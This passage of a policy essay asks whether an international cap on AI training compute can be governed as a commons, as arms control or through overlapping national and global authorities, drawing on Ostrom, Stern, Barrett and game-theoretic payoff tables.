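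The idea of "common-pool hazards" extends the argument to new technologies. As Berge and van Laerhoven (2011) explain it in *Governing the Commons for two decades*, a technology creates a commons problem when its use puts people other than its users at risk. Suppose fifty developers each do one training run, and each run has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Each developer keeps the profit from its own run and adds only a little to the total risk, much as Hardin's herdsman adds one more animal.

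The resemblance is limited by how much warning each problem gives. Herders can see an overused pasture thinning and have some time to respond, but fifty dangerous training runs could cause no visible change until one of them went wrong.

Stern found six differences between local and global commons. A local forest or fishery covers at most some thousands of square kilometres and has between tens and a few thousand users, whereas millions or billions of people affect the climate. Fishers take fish deliberately and live off them, but drivers heat the planet as a by-product of travel. Most of the damage in a village falls on the users, while emissions harm people on other continents or not yet born. Villagers usually share a culture and institutions. They can also learn from experience, because their resource recovers within a generation and is fairly stable, whereas carbon dioxide goes on driving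 climate change for at least a thousand years.

AI compute falls somewhere between the village forest and the climate in how hard it is to govern. It has few very large users, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is always deliberate. Learning from experience looks at least as hard as it is with the climate, because a disaster might leave no second chance and better methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

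The distribution of harm is less clear. Most people at risk from advanced AI own no AI chips and have no say over how companies use them. Their position resembles that of people harmed by climate change. But a developer who lost control of a superintelligence would be among the victims. Stern noted that large corporations can often escape the costs of a ruined resource by moving to another country or another line of business. AI developers who believed the worst warnings would know they couldn't escape this way, so they would have a stronger interest in restraint than an oil company does.

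Stern concluded that six of the eight principles apply to global commons. He rejected the principle of clear boundaries because the atmosphere has none, though he accepted that national borders can mark where each government enforces an agreement. His rejection looks too sweeping for AI, since a chip has an owner and a location, and the MIRI draft's rules apply to clusters above a set size.

He thought that rules could "possibly" fit the conditions of a global resource. The planet has too many ecological conditions for anyone to list, but some matter more than others. For example, because carbon dioxide lasts so long, giving countries a total carbon budget for 40 years may make more sense than setting a target for one year.

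Stern changed several of the principles he accepted. Ostrom wanted most users to take part in changing the rules, while Stern wanted "meaningful participation" by everyone with an interest in the resource or at risk from its use. These groups are nearly the same in a village but not under a compute cap, so whether a treaty meets the principle depends on which version is used. The MIRI draft gives two of the most important users seats on its Executive Council, while billions of people in other countries would bear the risk without a seat.

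Stern changed the monitoring principle even more. Ostrom's monitors were users or answered to users, but Stern wanted monitors who are independent of the main users and answer to all affected parties. The companies that use a global resource most heavily are often best placed to measure their use, but they have a reason to underreport it. Monitoring also has to cover the whole world, or harmful activity will move to places nobody monitors.

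Ostrom had found that communities do better when governments leave them to make their own rules. Stern warned that at a global scale, a company or a local government may use that freedom to push its costs onto everyone else, so higher authorities may need to restrict it in some matters and support it in others. Companies can still have their own reasons to behave well. Prakash and Potoski, whom Stern cites, studied firms that follow expensive voluntary pollution rules to protect their reputation with customers and competitors.

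Stern thought that graduated sanctions and cheap ways to settle disputes are "probably as important" globally as locally. But the parties to a global dispute may live under different legal systems or even in different centuries, and he did not say how an authority would punish one party on behalf of another.

He added four principles to Ostrom's eight: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion, plan for institutions to change, and involve several kinds of institution. His reason for the first two was that people who don't understand a resource can't know what to monitor or which violations matter most. Users also tend to act on whichever forecast lets them keep using the resource as before. The problem is especially awkward with AI, because many of the people who understand the largest systems work for the companies that a cap would restrict.

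More research would not settle the matter if governments distrusted whoever produced it. Berge and van Laerhoven describe Henry and Dietz's argument that trusting people to keep their promises is different from trusting information about those people. People are more likely to accept information when they trust its source and when it fits what they already believe. An American intelligence report about secret Chinese training runs might convince Washington but not Beijing. Ostrom's irrigators could inspect the canal themselves instead of relying on such reports.

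Stern's paper ends with seven principles for global commons, which Berge and van Laerhoven reproduce. They cover science, independent monitoring, participation, public discussion, support from higher authorities, a variety of connected institutions, and planning for change. The list omits Ostrom's principle on boundaries. It also has no separate entries for cheap dispute resolution or graduated penalties, although it mentions sanctioning under the variety of institutions. Stern's list may well suit global problems better than Ostrom's, but the evidence researchers had gathered for hers doesn't automatically support his.

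### How the principles did when researchers tested them

Most of that evidence comes from communities. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) collected 91 studies from the two decades after Ostrom's book that had tested her principles, directly or indirectly. They scored each study from 1 (strong evidence against the principles) to 5 (strong evidence in favour), and the average was 3.73. Detailed case studies of resources such as forests and fisheries averaged 3.85, while the nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33.

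Cox and colleagues then took 77 cases from the detailed studies. For each, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether it met each principle. They split three principles into two parts each. Many studies did not cover some of the principles, so each comparison uses between 22 and 63 cases. The table shows their results beside Stern's verdicts.

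| Principle | Does it apply globally, according to Stern? | Successes among communities that met it | Successes among communities that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around users | No | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | No | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Costs in proportion to benefits | Not considered separately | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
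| 3. Users help change the rules | Yes, reworded | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors are present | Yes, reworded | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | Yes, reworded | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | Yes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | Yes, reworded | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Yes | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

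Communities that met a principle succeeded more often in every row. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for every principle except nested enterprises, which narrowly missed it. This is good evidence that Ostrom's principles describe a real pattern in local commons.

The table gives less support to the argument that the principles carry over. Two of its largest differences concern boundaries around users, which Stern rejected at the global scale, and monitors who answer to users, whom he wanted to replace with independent monitors. Nested enterprises have the weakest support, although Dietz and colleagues had considered layered institutions especially relevant to large problems. Stern may have been right to change the principles on boundaries and monitoring, but his changes remove some of the features with the best record.

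Two forests in Nepal illustrate the finding on monitors. In Jylachitti, local users hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not oversee them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. The municipality had also banned the removal of all forest products, including the fallen twigs and leaves that villagers had always gathered for firewood and animal bedding, and compliance was very low. A ban that covers harmless customs as well as harmful ones is hard to enforce, which is a reason to exempt ordinary computing from a compute cap.

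The scoring was fairly loose. Two people scored each of the 91 studies, and the reviewers used the lower score when the two disagreed, but they did not double-check every judgement about the individual cases. When their impression differed from that of a study's author, they followed the author. The author knew whether the community had succeeded, and may have found it easier to see good institutions in a success. All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and found some of their material in the library of its research centre. The sample does include many failures, so it isn't just a collection of favourable examples.

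Recording a principle as "present" or "absent" can also hide the difference between a rule on paper and a rule in use. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties, but only one applied them strictly, and only that one managed its forest well. In a Tanzanian village, residents belonged to an assembly with power over the grazing land, but the assembly did not function as a place to make decisions. A treaty could easily contain articles on sanctions and participation that are not carried out in practice.

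The numbers also don't establish causation. In a study that Cox and colleagues discuss, Agrawal and Chhatre examined 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers were more likely to hire guards when a forest was already in trouble. Regular meetings, by contrast, can look more effective than they are, because a prosperous and trusting community may find it easier both to hold them and to look after its resource.

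The most serious gap in the evidence for an international agency is that Cox and colleagues did not analyse any large system beyond the community level. They said they could not answer empirically whether the principles work at larger scales, but they found it plausible that four of them would: matching costs to benefits, letting people take part in decisions, resolving conflicts and nesting institutions.

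Some of the communities that governed their own shared resources had help from a state. Irrigators in northern New Mexico have long taken disputes between communities to outside courts, and agreements those courts approved more than a century ago still govern how they share water. Ostrom and colleagues also pointed out that a national government can bring users together, give them information and help enforce their agreements. The United States and China have no authority above them that could do the same, which weakens the comparison between a treaty and a herders' contract.

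Oran Young, a specialist in international environmental agreements, doubted that a theory drawn from local cases could be scaled up. He preferred to diagnose each problem first and then look for institutions to suit it. Cox and colleagues thought the two approaches could be combined. They noted that permits had worked well for sulphur dioxide in the United States but might not work as well for carbon dioxide, even though both are air pollutants. The same caution applies to using the ozone treaty as grounds for treating a compute cap as another global commons.

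Singleton and Taylor explained Ostrom's successes differently. They thought the communities lasted because their members were "mutually vulnerable", which let them adopt and keep good rules. An irrigator who cheats has to face the same neighbours the next day and depends on them for much besides water. The United States and China can hurt each other, and an AI disaster could hurt both. But each may see a lead in AI as protection against the other, and a government that thinks this way will treat a rival's restraint as an opportunity.

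## The case that a compute cap is arms control, not a shared resource

Critics of the comparison with Ostrom's commons can argue that a compute cap has more in common with an arms control treaty than with a Swiss village's limit on how many cows may graze a mountain pasture. Governments that hoped to exploit each other's restraint have negotiated limits before, on battleships, nuclear warheads and poison gas. The United States and the Soviet Union were each trying to stop the other from building something dangerous, rather than managing a shared resource. Both had reasons to cheat, and neither would take the other's word.

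### Weapons treaties as the model

Scher and colleagues list precedents for the articles of the MIRI draft, and most come from arms control. The cap on training resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Smaller tests made it harder to develop the largest warheads, much as a limit on FLOP should make it harder to develop the most capable AI. A cap below what developers already use also has precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

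Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that governments can do such a thing, not that it will work for AI. They also need their agreement to work better than the treaties it is modeled on, because they think a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without joining, and North Korea, a former member, acquired it too.

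David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, finds all the usual comparisons incomplete. Non-proliferation keeps dangerous technology away from rogue states and terrorists, but the MIRI draft would also stop superpowers. Deterrence works only on people whom a threat can frighten, and Abecassis expects superintelligence to tempt some people whatever the risk. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) likens the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The wartime comparison also shows how much governments will spend when they feel threatened, since the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP at its peak.

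Abecassis concedes that the threat from AI may not seem clear, external or possible to defeat. The doubt about whether it is external is the most damaging. Neither Churchill nor Stalin had anything to gain from a stronger German army, but a member of an AI coalition might expect to gain by building the system that the coalition exists to prevent. Members would have to watch each other as well as outsiders, as Ostrom's irrigators did. Wartime alliances also tend to end with the war. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists soon resumed fighting each other after Japan surrendered, whereas the MIRI agreement might have to last for decades.

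### What arms control needed in order to work

Weapons treaties have depended on conditions that may not exist for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux doubts that the major powers will agree on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

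Chemical and biological weapons were also easier to give up because, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), they are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than ordinary weapons. AI is useful to both armies and companies, and leading the field brings prestige, which can make restraint look like weakness. Military rivalry and commercial competition would each push AI forward even if the other ended.

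*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) concludes that traditional arms control is rather poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every mental task. It proposes several alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* considers that separation extremely difficult, because the same models and chips serve both. A compute cap avoids this difficulty because it applies regardless of what a system is for, but it therefore requires governments to give up civilian benefits that a weapons treaty would leave alone.

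Even governments that want a limit have to agree on how to check it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a scientist. The negotiators did not resolve this disagreement or several others, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

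Daley expects the same trouble to be worse with AI, because each remedy can aggravate another problem. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes secrets. Limiting access to protect those secrets leaves doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the records help inspectors catch violations, but also help them work out things that the agreement was never meant to reveal. If China wanted proof that an American data centre was not running a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, detailed logs might provide it but might also reveal how an American company trains its best models. Daley mentions hardware that could verify how chips have run without disclosing the training method, which would ease this conflict if both governments trusted it.

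Daley analyses an agreement milder than a cap. The United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but they could go on building. Even this requires both countries to value advance warning of each other's runs. A country that expected a small lead to become a permanent monopoly would not want to alert its rival. Daley writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." He draws on arms control's verification methods but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI, since some nuclear treaties rested on parity and mutual vulnerability.

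### Whether compute is a common-pool resource

The case for arms control gains strength from Ostrom's own definition. Economists use the same two tests, exclusion and subtractability, to sort all goods into four kinds. The examples here come from Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*:

| | One user leaves less for others | One user leaves as much for others |
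|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude people | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource: ocean fish | Public good: a stable climate |

Compute is in the same category as the oil. It is subtractable, because while one company's model is training on a chip, nobody else can use that part of the chip's capacity. But the owner can keep others out with a locked door and a password, and a manufacturer can refuse to sell. Blomquist and colleagues describe compute infrastructure as both rivalrous, their word for subtractable, and excludable. A university mainframe can create a commons problem among the people entitled to use it, but an AI company's data centre has an owner who decides who gets in. Easy exclusion helps an agency that wants to control access to chips, but it also means that compute lacks one of the two properties that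 define a common-pool resource.

People can still choose to run a private good as a commons, as neighbours do when they buy a tractor together. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this for AI, including compute. Garrido-Merchán counts an institution as a commons if a defined community collectively decides who may use a resource, who must contribute and who benefits. The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC programme partly meet this definition by pooling publicly funded computing for researchers and other users, but officials decide who qualifies and the users do not govern themselves. Garrido-Merchán accepts that compute is the hardest part of AI to hold in common, because its owners can easily meter it and deny it to others.

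This kind of commons has a different purpose from a compute cap. Garrido-Merchán wants to narrow the gap between the few organisations with enormous clusters and everyone else, so a successful scheme would give more people access to large amounts of compute. A cap that worked would stop everyone, including a well-run public laboratory, from training above the limit. Countries could have both if they pooled chips for work the cap permits. But evidence that researchers can share a supercomputer fairly is of little help in predicting whether rival governments will leave one partly unused.

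### A shared margin of safety

Defenders of the comparison can concede all this about chips and argue that the shared resource is instead a margin of safety. Perhaps the world can absorb a certain amount of risky AI development before somebody loses control of a system, as the atmosphere can absorb a certain amount of carbon dioxide before the climate becomes dangerous. Each large training run would then use up part of that margin.

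This reading fits how harm spreads. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of control over a superintelligence as a public harm, because it would threaten the developer and the rival alike. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) warns of a "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's regulation puts the whole world at risk, just as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave.

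Blomquist and colleagues see AI safety as a possible public good, which could be compatible with treating it as a common-pool problem. A stable climate is a public good because one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, while the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon is a common-pool resource because each tonne emitted uses up some of it. AI safety could work the same way, with everyone benefiting from it and a few developers using up the margin that protects it.

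The comparison with a shared resource is strained because it is unclear what a training run uses up. If it uses up a safety margin, nothing suggests that the margin recovers when developers leave it alone, as fish stocks and pasture do. Safety research might enlarge it, but that would take deliberate work rather than natural regrowth. There is also no agreed way to measure the margin. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever power station emits it, whereas two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a harmless weather model and a system that writes computer viruses.

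Training runs may not deplete a shared stock at all. If fifty runs each carry the same small, independent risk and forty-nine go well, the fiftieth is as dangerous as the first, so the earlier ones used nothing up. If instead disaster follows as soon as any run exceeds some unknown size, a thousand smaller runs would do no harm. Only the size of the largest run would matter in that case, whereas a carbon budget works because total emissions matter.

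Knowledge does accumulate from run to run, though, and what developers publish or leak helps the next developer get further with the same compute. A margin that shrinks as dangerous knowledge spreads is a more plausible shared resource than one that shrinks with every FLOP, but a cap on the size of individual runs controls that margin only indirectly.

### Agreeing what not to do

The economist Scott Barrett offers a category that fits a compute cap and doesn't require identifying a stock. *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by the kind of effort countries must make to supply them. As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, asteroid defence is a "single best effort" because one capable country could divert an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating polio is a "weakest link" problem because the virus survives if even one country fails to act. Slowing climate change depends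 on "aggregate effort", so it can succeed without a country as small as Monaco.

Barrett has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", meaning agreements on what states ought not to do, and a compute cap belongs there. Countries supply the good by forgoing large training runs and whatever those runs might have earned them. If one run could be fatal, the cap also has a weakest link, although only a country capable of such a run could be one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement could work without worldwide membership if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

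Countries still need incentives to restrain themselves, and Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties shows how much the design of those incentives matters. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. Staying out became expensive, and each member could be fairly sure that the rest would stay in. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change put limits on only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. The MIRI draft copies part of Montreal's method by denying chips to countries that don't join.

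### One race, two different games

Whether countries need sanctions or mainly reassurance depends on how dangerous they think the race is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the race as supporters of racing see it. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 each instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Ostrom's two herders faced.

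These payoffs leave out any catastrophe that would hit both countries. Let *d* stand for the expected damage that one country's racing does to each of them. If a catastrophe would cost each country 100 units, and one country's racing adds a 1.5 per cent chance of it, then *d* is 1.5. If both race, each expects to lose about twice as much. One country's payoffs then look like this:

| | No danger, *d* = 0 | Some danger, *d* = 1.5 | Greater danger, *d* = 3 |
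|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −4 |

With *d* at 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. A country does best to pause if its rival pauses (a payoff of 3 against 2.5) and to race if its rival races (−1 against −1.5). It is therefore stable for both to pause or for both to race, and mistrust alone could lead them to race. With *d* at 3, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

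The table also shows how much trust a stag hunt needs. Compared with racing, pausing gains a country *d* − 1 if the rival pauses and *d* − 2 if the rival races. If *q* is the probability that the rival will pause, the average gain is:

*q*(*d* − 1) + (1 − *q*)(*d* − 2) = *q* + *d* − 2

Pausing is therefore better when *q* is greater than 2 − *d*. A government that puts *d* at 1.5 needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival. At 1.1 it needs to be more than 90 per cent confident, and at 1.9 more than 10 per cent. If *d* is below 1, pausing is worse at any level of confidence.

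An agency would have a different job in each case. In the stag hunt, it has to supply believable evidence that the rival is holding back, and good inspections might do that without any punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that sees evidence of restraint learns only that it can safely cheat. With *d* at 0, the agency would need a penalty of more than 1 unit to keep a country from racing alone, or more than 2 if it caught only half the cheats. Barrett (1999) points out that countries in a prisoner's dilemma may be unable to sustain the best outcome when there is no authority over them. If both rivals see the danger as great, the agency would mostly need to watch other countries.

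Two governments that disagree about the danger are worse off than two that share a moderate fear of it. Suppose one government puts *d* at 1.5 and the other thinks there is no danger. The sceptic races regardless, the worried government knows this, and so both race. Abecassis imagines a more hopeful disagreement, in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. On these numbers, the second government would hesitate only if it believed that its own racing added more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figure means little, but it shows that a government can support a cap without being convinced that disaster is likely.

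Whether racing creates a dilemma also depends on the assumed payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two careful players earn 1 each per round and two reckless ones earn 2 each. Without any danger, the players face no dilemma, because both earn more by racing. Mutual caution gives the higher expected total only when the risk that builds up from reckless play can exceed about 13 per cent.

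Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model in which one country may be ahead and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. As the countries come to see losing control as more damaging, a forced race can become a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other does, and then a pause that both want. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. As evidence that fear is growing, they cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Public worry can move governments, but these polls are only indirect evidence of what Washington believes and don't cover Beijing's views.

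Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI. They think its supporters underestimate the risks of racing and overestimate the winner's power to dominate everyone else. They grant that a country might be right to race if its rival were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because each country's behaviour influences the other's.

### Not knowing where the danger starts

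Experiments on climate negotiations suggest that a shared fear of catastrophe may not be enough to secure cooperation. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that when people know where a dangerous threshold lies, fear of crossing it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and they almost always avoid crossing it. Uncertainty about how bad the consequences would be makes little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies brings the prisoner's dilemma back. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, reached a similar result in theory, provided that avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs. In a further laboratory test, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups succeeded when uncertainty about the threshold was small and failed once it passed a certain level.

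Suppose, for example, that everyone knows disaster strikes at 100 units of pollution, and the group has reached 99. Nobody wants to add the last unit. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, one more unit adds only about one percentage point to the risk. Each polluter may find that risk worth taking, and total pollution rises.

AI looks like the uncertain case. The MIRI draft sets a precise legal limit, but that limit is not a known danger point, so a government could persuade itself that a training run slightly above it would add almost no risk. Roussel and colleagues found that two countries have more reason to pause when neither is sure it could win the race. Uncertainty about where the danger begins gives them less reason to pause. Research that narrowed the range of plausible danger thresholds could therefore strengthen a cap as much as additional inspectors would.

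### What commons scholars can answer

Commons scholars can defend applying Ostrom's principles to a compute cap even if they concede that the cap is not a shared resource. Garrido-Merchán describes how Charlotte Hess and Ostrom extended the study of commons to knowledge in 2007, even though reading a book or copying a dataset leaves just as much for others. People still have to store knowledge, check it and keep it usable, and that work suffers if everyone leaves it to someone else. On this broader view, the principles describe how a group maintains an arrangement when each member would rather leave the burden to the others, whatever the arrangement protects.

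A treaty rests on the kind of conditional promise that Ostrom's farmers made, to follow the rules as long as the others did. That promise is a sensible way to play a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. Governments that feared superintelligence but distrusted each other would need the same assurance that monitoring gave the farmers. They would still have to decide whom the agreement binds, who checks compliance and what follows a violation, even if they called it arms control.

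This answer is persuasive about which questions to ask, but less so about whether Ostrom's solutions will work. Her evidence came from places where users could check on each other at little risk. Letting an American inspector into a Chinese data centre is riskier than letting a farmer look at a neighbour's canal gate, because the inspector might learn something that would help the United States in a war.

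## The case for many overlapping authorities instead of one agency

Governments that distrust foreign inspectors might prefer to leave most enforcement to domestic bodies, and Ostrom's later work gives them an argument for doing so. She thought it was a mistake to rely on a single global authority to solve a global problem, and in her last years she argued this about climate change. Someone who accepts her argument could support a compute cap but oppose a powerful agency to enforce it.

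### From city police to the climate

The idea of overlapping authorities came from a debate over American cities. In 1961 Charles Tiebout, Robert Warren and Vincent Ostrom, whom Elinor later married, argued that many independent authorities could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with each other and had somewhere to take their disputes. They called such an arrangement polycentric. They were replying to a view, held by many scholars in the 1950s, that metropolitan areas had too many small governments and that the result was chaos.

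Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea on police departments. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she recalled comparing departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. The researchers never found a large department that gave residents better direct service than the smaller ones. In another study of 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people. Large units helped run a city well, but small and medium-sized ones were also necessary. A bad police department mostly harms its own suburb, though, so these studies are weak evidence about a danger that crosses borders.

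In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a World Bank paper, Ostrom (2009) applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. Governments had failed for decades to agree on fair and enforceable cuts, and waiting longer could use up the time left to prevent disaster. Even a treaty would work only if households, firms and cities changed their behavior, and she doubted that a purely global policy would earn enough of their trust.

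She also collected examples of major mistakes by large authorities. The European Union sets fishing policy centrally, and in 2003 about 22 per cent of the fish caught from the stocks it managed came from stocks too small to sustain the catch. The Kyoto Protocol's market in carbon credits rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making refrigerants. The credits became so valuable that some firms apparently produced the gas just to destroy it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for reductions that should have cost about €100 million. Christoph's permits would be cheaper for AI developers with good safety ratings, which could similarly tempt companies to look for the easiest way to earn the rating.

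Smaller authorities, meanwhile, had begun to act. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised to cut emissions, ten eastern states had started a carbon market, and London was charging drivers £8 to enter the centre on working days. These authorities could learn from each other's experiments, and they gained local benefits such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills.

Ostrom called a treaty a "vital, but missing step" and admitted that the local efforts had not yet produced a major reduction in emissions worldwide. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) describes how other scholars followed her in looking for workable policies below the global level. World emissions have kept rising since, so the approach has not been shown to work as a substitute for a treaty, although nobody knows how much higher emissions would be without the local efforts.

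Climate policy suits many small efforts because every tonne of emissions avoided helps, and cutting emissions often brings local benefits such as cleaner air. A company that gives up a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP saves on chips and electricity but loses the product, and people nearby get no comparable benefit. Some safety measures do benefit whoever adopts them, as insulating a house does. A company that keeps its AI agents contained avoids an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026, whatever its rivals do. Ostrom's argument for starting early and locally therefore applies better to those measures than to the cap.

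### Whether to centralise the governance of AI

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) studied the history of other international bodies. They found that a central institution has more political power than several small ones. It is also more efficient, because governments don't have to duplicate work or send diplomats to many forums, which poorer countries can hardly afford.

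But they warned that a central body can be slow and brittle. For example, the first round of world trade talks, in 1947, took months and involved about two dozen countries, while the round that began in 1986 had more than 120 participants and lasted over seven years. A central body also has to choose between strict rules, which drive countries away, and weak rules that everybody will accept.

A compute cap limited to a few countries could avoid some of the slowness, but brittleness is harder to avoid. The MIRI draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, so a dispute between the United States and China over an issue such as Taiwan could paralyse the only body able to change the rules. Several agreements with different members would not all fail at once.

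Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought other effects depended on the design. When several institutions exist, governments can "forum shop", taking each issue to whichever one suits them. This can weaken rules, but it can also let countries get round an institution that has stopped working. Separate bodies may contradict each other or learn to coordinate on their own. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or failing.

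Four years later, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) still thought it was too soon to choose. They compared a non-proliferation regime, a regime built on verification and an international monopoly, and could not tell which was most feasible, so they recommended policies that would be useful under all three. Capping the size of training runs is a narrower task than governing AI as a whole, which makes it a better candidate for a central body under Cihon, Maas and Kemp's test of coherence.

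### The layers in the drafts and the layers that exist

The main designs already spread the work over several levels. Belfield proposes combining national regulation with an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The MIRI draft looks more centralised, but it also requires members to have domestic agencies that carry out its rules. The United States and China would also run parallel verification, so neither would depend entirely on the other's findings.

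These designs are nested in Ostrom's sense, at least on paper, but governments would have to build them from the top down, unlike Murcia's assembly of canal officials. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would found a Council, and other countries, many of them starting from nothing, would then have to provide the agencies beneath it.

Neither superpower has finished building its own layer of oversight. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes agencies in both countries with partial responsibility for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and no settled way to coordinate their work. The US government has been improvising. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. *America Needs an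 Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. Customers in other countries had no say in the decision, which shows that a national authority can have global effects.

More permanent rules were also under discussion that month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, and a draft bill from two members of Congress, all within days of each other.

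Work on the national layer could matter even if a treaty is years away. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If governments signed a treaty in a crisis, they would have to carry it out at once. The MIRI draft gives them 120 days to find every covered cluster on their territory, which is very little time for a country that must first create an office to look for them. National agencies can prepare for a cap before one exists, so Ostrom's advice not to wait for a global agreement makes sense here.

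### One permissive country

If governments rely on national rules instead of a common limit, the activity they restrict can shift to places with weaker rules. Ostrom called this leakage. For example, a European chemical company facing strict carbon rules may move production to a country with none, so the emissions continue there. Leakage can also happen through prices. If one region restricts logging, timber becomes more expensive, and landowners in other regions have more reason to clear their forests.

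Both kinds could affect AI. A chemical company has to build a new factory to move production abroad, whereas a developer can rent chips in another country remotely. And if most countries banned large training runs, the ban would increase the reward for evading it, because a company in a country that allowed them would have fewer competitors and could charge more for its best model.

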